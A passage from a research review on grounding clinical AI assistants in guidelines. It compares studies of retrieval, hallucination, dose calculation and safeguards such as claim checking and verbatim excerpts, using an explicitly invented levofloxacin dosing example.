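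Results from other studies differ on whether stronger models benefit more from retrieval. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar whose document collection had a relevant passage for 96.5% of questions. Retrieval still lowered scores on HealthBench, a test of open-ended health answers, by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The developers kept retrieval because it makes answers traceable and supplies local information. In contrast to the HealthBench result, *MRAG* (2026), which introduces a biomedical benchmark for retrieval, found that larger models tended to benefit more.

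The difficulty of the questions may explain some of this. Passages on facts a strong model already knows add little and can distract it. On unfamiliar material, such as a drug dose that changed after the model was trained, it may be better than a small model at using the passages. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, since filtering and rewriting helped it only on tests where it had more room to improve.

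### Giving the model the whole guideline

Many models can now easily accept a typical NICE guideline in full, so a system may not need to search for passages within it. The system still has to choose the guideline, because all 300 would total about 2.9 million words, too many for a model that accepts a million tokens.

Choosing the relevant monographs may not need keyword or embedding search. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked up to five monographs from the list of titles. Its picks included the right one in 97.3% of treatment scenarios but only 56.1% of diagnosis scenarios, where the patient's symptoms could fit many conditions.

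The Google team also compared full monographs with condensed excerpts of single sections, such as a treatment decision tree. The table shows how often plans from the weakest and strongest of the seven Gemini models followed the guidance.

| Text in the prompt | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| Up to five full monographs, chosen by the model | 73.2% | 88.9% |
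| Excerpts from up to five monographs, chosen by the model | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The correct full monograph | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The correct excerpt | 86.1% | 96.2% |

Every model did better with excerpts than with full monographs. Full monographs cover many kinds of patients, and the models sometimes applied advice meant for other patients. For example, one patient had back pain with foot weakness, which called for an immediate MRI scan. Gemini usually ordered the scan at once when given the excerpt, but with the full monograph it usually followed the rule for uncomplicated back pain and delayed the scan.

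Excerpts can leave out something the patient needs. In a Crohn's disease scenario, the excerpt on investigations led the model to order every required test but miss the antibiotics, which the monograph listed under treatment.

The comparison favors excerpts because the researchers generated the scenarios from the same extracted records they used as excerpts. The excerpts were also more structured than the monographs, so their shorter length may not explain the whole gain. Still, the result suggests that a system needs to select passages from a guideline even when the whole guideline fits in the prompt.

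AlMannaa and colleagues compared hybrid retrieval with putting everything in the prompt, using patients' records rather than guidelines. Their system merged BM25 and embedding results by reciprocal rank fusion, reranked them and gave the best passages to models from the Qwen2.5 family. It did better overall than supplying the patient's full set of notes, which ran to 131,000 tokens for some patients. It did worse on questions that required following a patient's history over time, because those depend on information scattered across many notes.

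This supports selecting passages but not necessarily merging two searches, since the comparison was with the full record. The team chose a hybrid design partly because of results from Stuhlmann and colleagues, who did not test a merged search.

### When sources conflict

A retrieved passage can also contradict what the model learned in training. Kim and colleagues describe a patient with a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL. GPT-4o correctly judged this hormone level normal without retrieval. With retrieval, it incorrectly called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that did not apply to the question.

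The same tendency is useful when the passage is newer than the model's training. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* tested this with 630 scenarios in which the guidance had recently changed. In one, a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The old American guideline advised drug treatment at a risk of 10% or more, and the 2025 version lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he now qualifies for treatment.

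With no guideline in the prompt, an average of 70.9% of the seven models' plans followed the updated advice. Supplying the new edition raised this average by 15.0 percentage points, while supplying the old edition lowered every model's score below its no-guideline baseline. Retrieving from an outdated index can therefore be worse than not retrieving, even with current models.

Supplying guidance from the wrong country also sharply reduced the share of correct plans. American guidelines recommend a statin for all adults aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes, while NICE bases the decision on the patient's calculated risk, so they lead to opposite recommendations for a 46-year-old woman at low risk. Supplying the correct region's edition raised the score for international scenarios by 18.9 points, but only to 77.0%. The models missed some local details even when given the correct text.

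These tests supplied one edition at a time, but a real search can return both, and the model then has to decide which to follow. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* cites research finding that conflicting guidelines can mislead even state-of-the-art models. The models that Zeng and colleagues tested often adopted a revision only in part, even when the prompt included evidence for it.

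*ARCagent* (2026) describes a system that keeps a registry of known disagreements between guidelines and adapts its search to each question. An LLM judge gave it 95.3%, compared with 89.3% for a version without the adaptive search. On questions about guideline conflicts, the gain was 6.3 points. The comparison tested only the adaptive search, so it doesn't show how much the registry contributed. A registry also covers only the conflicts that someone has recorded.

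## Whether grounding reduces unsupported recommendations

Language models make far fewer unsupported or false claims when they receive the guideline text that answers the question. Grounding improves the correctness of their answers less consistently and helps most with details the models did not learn in training. The studies of guideline answers don't show that combining keyword and embedding search caused these gains.

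### Seventy questions about NICE guidelines

Lewis, Thio and colleagues tested answers as well as retrieval. They compiled 70 questions by hand, each with a reference answer from a single NICE guideline. Five models answered the questions first without retrieved text and then with the ten top-ranked passages from the hybrid search and reranker. GPT-4.1-Mini scored how faithful each answer was to the guideline text.

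| Model | Faithfulness from memory | Faithfulness with NICE passages |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 55.0% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 56.6% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.3% |

The paper's abstract highlights o4-mini's gain of 64.7 percentage points, which was the largest because o4-mini had by far the lowest score from memory. The other four models gained 40 to 43 points. Meditron3-8B scored only 43.0% from memory even though it was trained on medical text, so that training did not remove the need for the documents.

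For these questions, the judge found that the ten passages the search returned always contained the information in the reference answer. The experiment therefore shows how models answer when they have the right text. The benefit might be smaller when a clinician's question is vague or needs two guidelines.

Some of the few remaining errors came from the judge. The o4-mini answer that lost the most marks, about thyroid tests, was correct. The judge misread an indented line in the guideline and concluded that one follow-up test applied only to children.

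### Why the contrast is exaggerated

The scores for answers given from memory make the ungrounded models look worse than they were. The judge checks a grounded answer against the passages the model was given. An ungrounded model gets no passages, so the judge must have checked its answer against guideline text the model didn't have.

A model without documents might recommend "levofloxacin, 500 mg, twice a day, for five days" for pneumonia, and add that the drug can damage tendons, can disturb the heart rhythm and needs a lower dose when the kidneys work poorly. All seven claims are true, but the row in the NICE table supports only the first four. The answer's faithfulness is therefore 4/7, or 57%, which is close to GPT-4.1's score from memory.

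The prompts also differed. The grounded models were told to use only the supplied passages, which discourages extra claims. The ungrounded models were told to use only NICE guidelines, which they had to recall from training. Comparing both sets of answers with the reference answers would have shown how many more of the grounded answers were correct, but the study reports no such score for the ungrounded models.

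A fairer comparison is Claude Sonnet 4 with the ability to search NICE's website, which scored 88.3%, up from 58.9% without search. Ordinary web search produced almost three quarters of the gain that Claude got from the purpose-built system. The 88.3% may be too low, because Claude could have read a different NICE page from the one the judge used.

### Faithful answers that clinicians called unsafe

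Seven NHS clinicians rated the grounded answers from o4-mini and GPT-4.1 to the same 70 questions. GPT-4.1's answers received 98.7% of the available marks for accuracy and o4-mini's received 96.6%. The clinicians marked no answer as completely wrong. On average, each clinician judged 1.0 of GPT-4.1's answers and 3.0 of o4-mini's to be unsafe.

Most of the unsafe answers were incomplete. For example, some left out part of the criteria for cancer screening. Faithfulness scores don't reflect such omissions because they are based only on the claims an answer makes. In the study, o4-mini had the highest faithfulness score but gave three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4.1.

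The clinicians did not rate any ungrounded answers. The 67% reduction in unsafe responses reported in the abstract is the difference between the two grounded models, not an effect of grounding. *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models in Guideline-Concordant Prostate-Specific Antigen Testing* (Tung, Le and colleagues) also lacks an ungrounded comparison. Its grounded system followed prostate-testing guidelines in 95.5% of its answers, compared with 74.1% for junior clinicians who could look things up, but the same model might have done well without the guidelines.

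### Five models and a mouth cancer guideline

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. Five models answered 50 questions about the German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without retrieved passages, and with the same instructions both times. The system merged BM25 and embedding results by reciprocal rank fusion, reranked the top 20 and gave the model five of them.

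The judge was Claude Sonnet 5, whose developer, Anthropic, made none of the tested models. It was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not which model wrote the answer or whether that model had the guideline. It rated accuracy from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully in line with the guideline), with 3 meaning partly correct but missing key information.

The judge also flagged answers for "content-level hallucination", the paper's term for invented specific details and for claims that contradict the reference answer or established medical knowledge. A true statement from outside the guideline doesn't count, so this measure avoids the main problem with the NICE comparison.

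| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with guideline | Hallucination from memory | Hallucination with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

Across the five models, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80). The three weaker models gained the most, and the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 could be due to chance.

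The stronger models also had less room to improve, since GPT-5 could gain at most 0.82 points. On 25 additional questions about the same guideline, the average gain was 1.11 points, and DeepSeek gained as much as Mistral. GPT-5's gain of 0.64 points was also statistically significant. Strong models can therefore benefit when the questions are hard enough. On 20 questions from a second guideline, which covers a form of jaw damage caused by certain bone drugs, accuracy rose by 1.07 points and hallucination fell from 40% to 4%.

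Better retrieval might improve the answers further. DeepSeek scored 4.44 for accuracy with the search, which had a recall of 92% at five passages. When the researchers gave it the correct section of the mouth cancer guideline directly, its accuracy rose to 4.96 and the judge found no hallucinations.

### How much depends on the scorer

Three experts in mouth and jaw surgery also rated the answers and found almost the same gain in accuracy, 0.61 points. But even after the researchers removed the citations, the experts guessed which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, so they may have favored those answers. The researchers validated the language model judge against the same experts' scores, so it could share their bias even though it wasn't told which answers were grounded.

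The hallucination rates are less certain than the accuracy scores. In an earlier round, the experts used a similar definition and flagged only 1.3% to 10% of answers from the four models other than GPT-5. They flagged 7.3% of answers from a GPT-5 chatbot that had the guideline, more than for three of the ungrounded models. Vollmer and colleagues don't consider the rates from the two rounds directly comparable. In the later round, the rate fell in every model with retrieval, which is good evidence that retrieval reduces false claims. But 42% isn't a reliable estimate of how often ungrounded models make them.

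Length matters too, because a longer answer has more chances to include a false claim. Answers from memory averaged 484 words, while grounded answers averaged 264. After the researchers adjusted for length, the accuracy gain was 0.48 points and the drop in hallucination was still large.

*MAM-AI*, which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports another problem with automated scoring: a judge can have a high agreement rate with doctors and still miss errors. The study compared possible judges with doctors who had marked whether answers met certain criteria. A judge that always replied "met" would have recognized none of the unmet criteria, yet it would have agreed with the doctors' consensus 85.2% of the time because most answers did meet the criteria. The judge chosen for the study agreed only 81.6% of the time but recognized 67.9% of the unmet criteria.

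Basu and Huynh reviewed 44 studies of ways to reduce hallucination in healthcare, 18 of which covered RAG. They report that RAG reduced hallucinations by 30% to 50%, much less than the roughly 90% on the mouth cancer guideline. This range is only a rough guide, because they rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality and the studies differed too much to combine into one estimate.

### Antibiotic advice in Oxford

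A hospital's own guidelines are a stronger test, because a model may never have been trained on them. *An antibiotic chatbot* (Eyre, Corrigan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the infection guidelines of Oxford University Hospitals. It finds relevant sections with keyword matching and a medical embedding model. Then gpt-oss-20b, a small language model that runs on local computers, writes the answer.

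The chatbot answered 186 of 200 simulated questions. A language model graded 162 of the answers as fully correct, 14 as partly correct and 10 as incorrect. The team also tested models without the local guidelines.

| Model | Oxford guidelines | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 162 of 186 (87%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | 21 of 186 (11%) |
| gpt-5.4 | No | 92 of 200 (46%) |

The grounded chatbot was fully correct on 81% of all 200 questions, counting those it did not attempt as failures. This was much better than gpt-5.4, a far more capable model, did without the guidelines. The team reports no results for gpt-5.4 with the guidelines, so the comparison doesn't show how much a stronger model would gain from them.

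This test measured agreement with Oxford's guidelines, and some of the ungrounded answers may have been reasonable elsewhere. According to EMJ's news report on the study, *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain*, the researchers asked gpt-5.4 for locally relevant advice. But the model had no access to the hospital's own choices. For a doctor in Oxford, the right answer depends partly on those choices, so the gain is useful even if it overstates the improvement in general medical knowledge.

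At least two infection specialists reviewed each answer to another 66 questions, which people had written. The guidelines covered 57 of them, and the chatbot answered 46 of those fully correctly (81%) and 10 partly correctly (18%). It identified only five of the other nine as outside the guidelines. A multi-stage version raised the fully correct share to 84%, or about two more questions.

EMJ reports that the specialists found nothing incorrect in about 86% of the responses, so roughly one in seven contained an error. The errors included unsuitable antibiotics and wrong doses. On the simulated questions, the chatbot also did worse in complex cases, such as those involving poor kidney function. The invented patient with pneumonia, who needs an adjusted dose of levofloxacin, would be one such case.

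### Drug data organized by gene

Some prescribing depends on a patient's genes. For example, people with certain variants of the gene CYP2C19 cannot properly activate clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots. The Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) publishes recommendations that link such variants to drugs and doses. Its data are highly structured, so they should suit a system that looks up the right row.

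In *Evidence-grounded clinical pharmacogenomics question answering system using large language models*, Arafin combined CPIC's data with guideline information from ClinPGx, another source on genes and drugs. The system filters records by keyword and uses embeddings to compare them with the question. Arafin tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in their original form, with extra training on the subject, and with hybrid retrieval. Automatic measures and manual checks covered correctness, relevance, completeness and clarity.

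Qwen did well in its original form. Llama improved greatly with both retrieval and the extra training, but the extra training alone did not always help. The study, a thesis under embargo until May 31, 2027, supports the idea that retrieval can help a small model with specialized drug data. Its public abstract gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. Llama's best result also can't be attributed to retrieval alone, since that version had the extra training.

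The same difficulty affects *DrugRAG* (2025), which describes a system for pharmacy questions. The system adds at most 200 words of structured drug information, such as indications, dose limits and contraindications. It finds this information by searching with reasoning written by o3, a strong model, instead of the original question. According to the paper, the system's gains come from the whole process and not only from the retrieved evidence, since o3 may help to frame the question.

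### Why other studies found losses

These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose experts found that retrieval slightly lowered factuality. One difference is that searches of their much broader collection returned mostly irrelevant passages.

But searching a narrow collection does not guarantee better answers. *MAM-AI* searches only 87 guidelines and reference documents on maternal, newborn and reproductive health, yet retrieval did not improve the answers of the small model it runs on a phone. Rewriting the model's instructions, however, cut the share of answers that merely told the nurse to refer the patient to a doctor from 33% to about 3% and roughly doubled the amount of correct guidance.

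Felde, Buchkremer and colleagues (2026) also had mixed results with guidelines in *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*. They tested five models on ten rheumatology cases. The best treatment score with retrieval was 73%, and the best without it was 72%, from a different model. Ten cases are too few for a one-point difference to mean anything. Two rheumatologists judged 9% of all responses unsuitable for clinical use. Some of these relied on earlier treatments that the patient had never received, an error that guideline text can't correct.

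A better explanation is that the questions matched the documents more closely in some tests than in others. The NICE and German questions and their reference answers came from the guidelines that the systems searched. The main questions in the *MAM-AI* tests came from other sources, including cases written by nurses in Kenya. For another set of questions, doctors had written the scoring criteria without using the assistant's documents. A passage can be relevant to such a question and still lack the information needed to meet the scoring criteria.

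Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this directly. Their questions included 80 from BioASQ, whose expert answers come from PubMed abstracts. They gave the models either PubMed abstracts or textbook passages, then scored each answer by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order.

| Model | No retrieval | Textbooks | PubMed abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
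| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.9 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.6 | 22.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0 | 22.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 22.2 | 23.7 | 24.5 |

On BioASQ, retrieving PubMed abstracts raised the ROUGE-L score by an average of 4.4 points, and retrieving textbooks raised it by 1.2. The PubMed collection held 16.2 million abstracts, so a very broad collection can help when it contains the source of the answers. On the six other sets of open questions, retrieval usually changed the score by less than one point and often lowered it. Part of the gain on BioASQ may come from copying the wording of the abstracts, which raises ROUGE-L whether or not the answer becomes more accurate.

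The gains can still be real when the questions match the documents, because hospitals write guidelines to answer questions that their staff ask, and they want the answers to follow those guidelines. But the figures apply only to questions that the documents cover.

The model's existing knowledge also matters. In Oxford, where the answers depended on local policy, the same model's share of fully correct answers rose from 11% to 87%. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested models on unusual cases that guidelines do not cover. The models did poorly without retrieval, and retrieved case reports improved the answers of models that can handle long inputs, such as GPT-5.2.

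Retrieved passages don't always help a model that lacks knowledge, though. The small model in *MAM-AI* scored only about a fifth as well as a much larger one on open health questions, so it had much to gain from the passages, but they did not help it on average. Its developers suspect that it makes poor use of the text it receives. Model size alone doesn't determine how well a model uses such text, since the small model in Oxford used its guidelines well.

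The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. The largest gains on NICE questions were in faithfulness, which favors grounded answers, while Kim and colleagues measured whether claims were true. But this can't fully explain the disagreement, because accuracy also rose on the German guideline and the Oxford comparison measured correctness.

The age of the models is a weaker explanation. The studies that found losses with broad collections used models from 2024, and newer models may handle irrelevant text better. But *MAM-AI* found no benefit with a recent model, Gemma 4.

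The evidence best fits a combination of these causes. Grounding helps when the documents contain the answer, the model doesn't already know it, and the model can apply the text to the question. In a stronger test, clinicians would write questions from real cases, and specialists would rate the same model's answers with and without the guidelines. The ungrounded results reported from Oxford are for the simulated questions, not for the ones specialists reviewed.

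### Whether hybrid search deserves the credit

A comparison with no retrieval shows what a whole system adds, not what hybrid search contributes.

| Study | Search | Answers compared with no retrieval | Answers compared with a single search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, Thio and colleagues | Hybrid, then reranker | Yes | No |
| Vollmer and colleagues | Hybrid, then reranker | Yes | No |
| Eyre and colleagues | Keywords and embeddings | Yes | None in the abstract |
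| Arafin | Keyword filter and embeddings | Yes | None in the abstract |
| Felde and colleagues | Embeddings, then reranker | Yes | Not a hybrid system |
| *MAM-AI* | Embeddings | Yes | Not a hybrid system |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Keywords, embeddings and hybrid | Yes | Yes |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues isolated the effect of hybrid search on answers and found no consistent advantage, but they searched abstracts, textbooks and health websites, not guidelines. The earlier studies of exam questions also isolated this effect, and their results conflicted.

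For NICE guidelines, embedding search alone put the right passage in the first ten results almost as often as the full system did. If the 70 handwritten questions were similar to the generated ones, embedding search alone would probably have produced most of the gain in faithfulness.

The same argument doesn't apply to Oxford, where local guidelines may contain abbreviations and ward names that an embedding model handles badly, so keyword matching could matter more. The German study would be easier to extend, because Vollmer and colleagues have published their code, index and search logs. Other researchers could use these to repeat the 50 questions with BM25 alone and with embeddings alone.

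## Dose rules, verification and refusal to answer

A system can retrieve the right formulary entry and still recommend the wrong dose, because the model has to apply that entry to the patient's age, weight, allergies, kidney function and other drugs. Rules written by clinicians improve these recommendations considerably. Developers also add safeguards that check an answer, limit it to quotations or withhold it, but each either misses errors or makes the system less useful.

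### From the right entry to the right dose

Suppose the invented patient with pneumonia is a 78-year-old woman who weighs 52 kg and has a blood creatinine of 150 µmol/L. Her penicillin allergy rules out co-amoxiclav, so the system chooses levofloxacin, 500 mg twice a day, from the NICE table. It also retrieves this rule, which is invented and not for real use:

> Levofloxacin: if creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min, give the usual first dose, then halve every later dose.

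The record contains her creatinine but not her creatinine clearance. Doctors often estimate clearance with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which for women is:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight × 1.04 / creatinine

Her clearance is therefore 62 × 52 × 1.04 / 150, or 22 mL/min, so the rule applies and she should have 500 mg once and then 250 mg twice a day. But if the record has no weight and the model assumes 75 kg, the result is 32 mL/min. She then keeps getting 500 mg, double what the rule allows, even though the retrieved passage, the formula and the arithmetic are all correct.

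The model also has to check her other drugs. If she takes prednisolone, a corticosteroid, NICE's warning against combining corticosteroids with fluoroquinolones applies. To apply such warnings, a system has to identify the drug in each product. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, as clopidogrel in one review and as an opioid in another.

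Language models make mistakes in the calculations too. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for three invented patients with kidney failure. Agreement with doses from the medical literature averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a medical tool that cited real sources in every answer. In one answer, Claude correctly worked out how fast a toddler would clear the drug but recommended 32 to 40 mg/kg a day, half or less of the 80 to 120 mg/kg in the literature. It also gave an hourly rate ten times the true figure. The chatbots were 2025 versions, so current models may do better.

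A calculator removes the arithmetic errors but still needs the right inputs. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), a tool calculated one patient's creatinine clearance correctly because the model had extracted every value the tool needed. In another case, the model failed to infer that a patient had high cholesterol, although the notes listed atorvastatin, which treats it.

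Models also keep applying rules to patients the rules don't cover. For *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 467 multiple-choice questions about drug safety. Some described a fixed patient, while others came from sets in which one fact, such as age, kidney function or pregnancy, changed so that a safety rule started or stopped applying.

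The 28 models averaged 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the changed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but its score fell from 87.7% to 69.9%, and it answered both versions of a case correctly only 48.3% of the time. Many models did worse when the change removed a warning than when it triggered one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 35.3% on the first kind of change and 62.0% on the second. The explanations often mentioned the new fact, but the answers kept the old warning. The models answered from memory, so they may have made some errors because they lacked the rule. Retrieval could supply the rule, but the model would still have to determine whether it applies.

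### Choosing antibiotics for 331 patients with pneumonia

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, tested a system on real patients like the invented one, using the records of 331 people treated for pneumonia at two hospitals in Beijing. The internal test set contained 70 of the 233 patients from the first hospital, and the external test set contained all 98 patients from the second. For each patient, the system received the admission notes and seven laboratory measures of liver and kidney function.

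The model's prompt combined information from three sources. First, the system summarized the patient's record, converted the summary to an embedding and found the five most similar earlier cases, along with the antibiotics those patients received. It then searched a knowledge graph of Chinese guidelines, with 1,637 items and 2,077 relationships, such as which drugs need dose adjustment in which conditions. Finally, it added rules clinicians had written about severity, likely bacteria, drug combinations, contraindications and liver and kidney function.

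The study uses vector search plus graph search. The graph software has a "hybrid" mode, but this combines details about single items with broader relationships. The study therefore provides no evidence about combining keyword and embedding search.

Two respiratory physicians decided the correct treatment for each patient after reviewing the record, including the antibiotics that the patient's doctors had ordered. The researchers scored the system by F1, calculated from precision (P), the share of recommended drugs that are correct, and recall (R), the share of correct drugs recommended:

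F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If the correct treatment is levofloxacin alone and the system recommends levofloxacin and ceftriaxone, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The researchers averaged this score over all patients. For the dosing score, the dose (within 5%), frequency and route also had to match.

These are the internal test results with the language model DeepSeek-V3:

| Version | F1 for drug | F1 for drug and dose |
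|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.811 | 0.754 |
| Without the guideline graph | 0.784 | 0.712 |
| Without the rules | 0.743 | 0.647 |
| Without similar cases | 0.716 | 0.595 |
| Rules only | 0.723 | 0.623 |
| Guideline graph only | 0.645 | 0.564 |
| Similar cases only | 0.625 | 0.566 |
| Model alone | 0.491 | 0.408 |

The rules alone produced nearly three quarters of the improvement in drug selection and more than 60% of the improvement in dosing. The guideline graph added least, and the rules did slightly better without it. But 70 patients are too few to rank the parts reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the full system's drug score runs from 0.737 to 0.876, which includes both the score with the graph removed and the score with the rules removed.

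The gain was larger at the second hospital, where F1 rose from 0.416 to 0.861 for the drug and from 0.313 to 0.850 for the drug and dose. Other models also improved; for example, GPT-4o's drug score on the internal test rose from 0.294 to 0.771.

Removing similar cases lowered the scores most, but part of their benefit may come from helping the system match local habits. They show what doctors at the hospital usually prescribe, and the physicians who set the reference answers started from those doctors' prescriptions. Quinolones, the group that includes levofloxacin, made up 53% of the antibiotics in the internal test and 72% at the second hospital. A system that favored quinolones would often match the reference answers, whether or not quinolones were the best choice. The researchers suggest that the narrower range of antibiotics at the second hospital may partly explain the higher scores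 there.

On the internal test, the system's dosing score was 0.706 for patients with liver or kidney impairment, a group that includes the invented patient, and 0.794 for the others. Physicians reviewed 45 of its errors and judged 43 safe but not ideal and two potentially unsafe. In those two, the system had taken too little account of liver or kidney function. The records had no reliable body weights, so the system could not have used the Cockcroft-Gault formula.

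### Rules in the prompt and rules in software

Zhang, Li and colleagues put their rules in the prompt, where the model can misread or ignore them. Software can enforce a rule instead. *MedRule-KG* (2025) compares the two designs for drug interactions. In one, the prompt lists the safety rules and relevant facts, such as which drug slows the breakdown of another. In the other, a program also applies the rules to the same facts after the model answers. If the model calls a combination safe but it is unsafe under the rules, the program changes the answer. The final answer always follows the rules, but it will be wrong if a rule or a fact is wrong.

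*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) measured the benefit of software rules in MedDEx, a system that plans cancer treatment. Fixed rules match the patient to a guideline scenario, and a calculator works out the cancer's stage. When a language model chose the scenario instead, agreement with the reference treatment plans fell by 4.7 percentage points. Without the calculator, staging accuracy fell by 18.8 points. Giving the model all nine guidelines instead of the relevant one lowered agreement on treatment by 15.7 points, so selecting the right guideline mattered more than using rules to choose the scenario.

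Software rules need structured data, but hospital records often contain the relevant facts as free text. This is why the rule-based software that Zhu and colleagues compared with PharmGraph-Auditor found none of the risks specific to groups such as frail older patients. For the invented patient, a language model could find the age, weight and creatinine in the notes, and a program could calculate the clearance and apply the dose rule. If the weight were missing, the program could request it instead of assuming one.

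### Three safeguards and one wrong dose

Suppose the system retrieves only the NICE row and tells the clinician to give this patient levofloxacin, 500 mg twice a day for five days. Three common safeguards would treat this error differently:

| Safeguard | How it works | Effect on the wrong dose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking | A model compares each claim with the source and rewrites those that contradict it | The dose passes, because the NICE row supports it | Missed errors, and changes to correct claims |
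| Verbatim answers | A model selects guideline text, and the clinician sees only that text | The clinician sees the NICE dose and has to adjust it | Missing or unnecessary text |
| Abstention | The system declines when the question or the evidence fails a test | The system withholds the dose if the test looks for kidney dosing | Unanswered questions |

### Checking each claim after the answer is written

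The cardiology system that Masimov and colleagues built first has GPT-5.4 answer from memory. It then splits the answer into separate claims and retrieves five guideline passages for each. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, labels every claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the system checks the new answer, repeating this up to three times. (Self-MedRAG, by contrast, searches again when too many claims lack support.)

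The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker marked as refuted on its first pass. Of these, 284 (47%) were real errors. The checker was wrong about another 235, which the guideline supported. The rest followed other sources or other versions of the guideline.

The checker also missed many errors. Three runs together exposed 42 to 47 of the 59 distinct errors behind these claims, and a single run caught only 36% to 41%. These detection rates may be too high, because the researchers looked for errors only among claims that at least one run had flagged.

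Rewriting completely fixed 38 of the 59 distinct errors. But the checker had also wrongly refuted 75 distinct claims. Rewriting turned 15 of these into errors and weakened another 17. Weakening a claim about a dose might mean replacing the number with "a reduced dose".

According to the paper, 1.7% of the final answers contained a genuine error, and the correction step introduced 35% of those errors. But this count includes only claims that the checker still refuted at the end. To find out what the checker had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing its verdicts and found five errors. After adjusting for the sampling method, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 claims across 1,920 answers. The 1.7% figure is based on only 49 errors, so the true share of answers with an error is probably well above 1.7%.

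The errors the checker accepted were small. For instance, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. Such errors can matter in dosing because a dose rule may depend on which side of a threshold a patient falls.

A second checker can show which claims a person should review. When GPT-5.4 rechecked a sample of the accepted claims, 3 of the 11 it disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 it accepted. A hospital could send the disputed claims to a pharmacist.

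### Showing only the guideline's own words

*Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot at University College London Hospitals that shows guideline text without rewriting it. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, chooses a guideline from a list and then gives the numbers of the lines that answer the question. Software displays those lines, so the answer can't contain invented text, but the model can still choose the wrong lines.

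In automatic tests on six guidelines, the chatbot found every line in the reference answers, but on average only 43% of the lines it displayed were in those answers. For questions about a hot swollen joint, only 10% were. Seven doctors then rated 55 answers and found major omissions in two. The chatbot answered each question once for the doctors but five times in the automatic tests, which may explain why the automatic tests showed no omissions. Typing three questions and getting the answers took 34 seconds on average, while finding the answers by hand took 90 seconds.

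A follow-up paper, *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026), compared two ways of selecting text with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. One prompt told the model to include any line that might be relevant. The other asked it to copy the smallest set of sentences that answered the question and covered safety. Three clinicians on the research team rated the answers to 96 questions.

| Rating | Any relevant line | Smallest safe extract |
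|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Unnecessary additions | 29.2% | 13.5% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |

When asked for a short answer, the model left out something important in one answer in six, even though the prompt told it to keep safety-critical sentences. Selecting lines more freely avoided these omissions but gave the clinician more to read, especially with longer documents. On full NICE guidelines, GPT-5 mini's line selections averaged 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28.

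The model also selects only one guideline, so it could not combine the NICE drug choice with the BNF dose for the invented patient. The tests left out tables and flowcharts, although much dosing advice is in tables.

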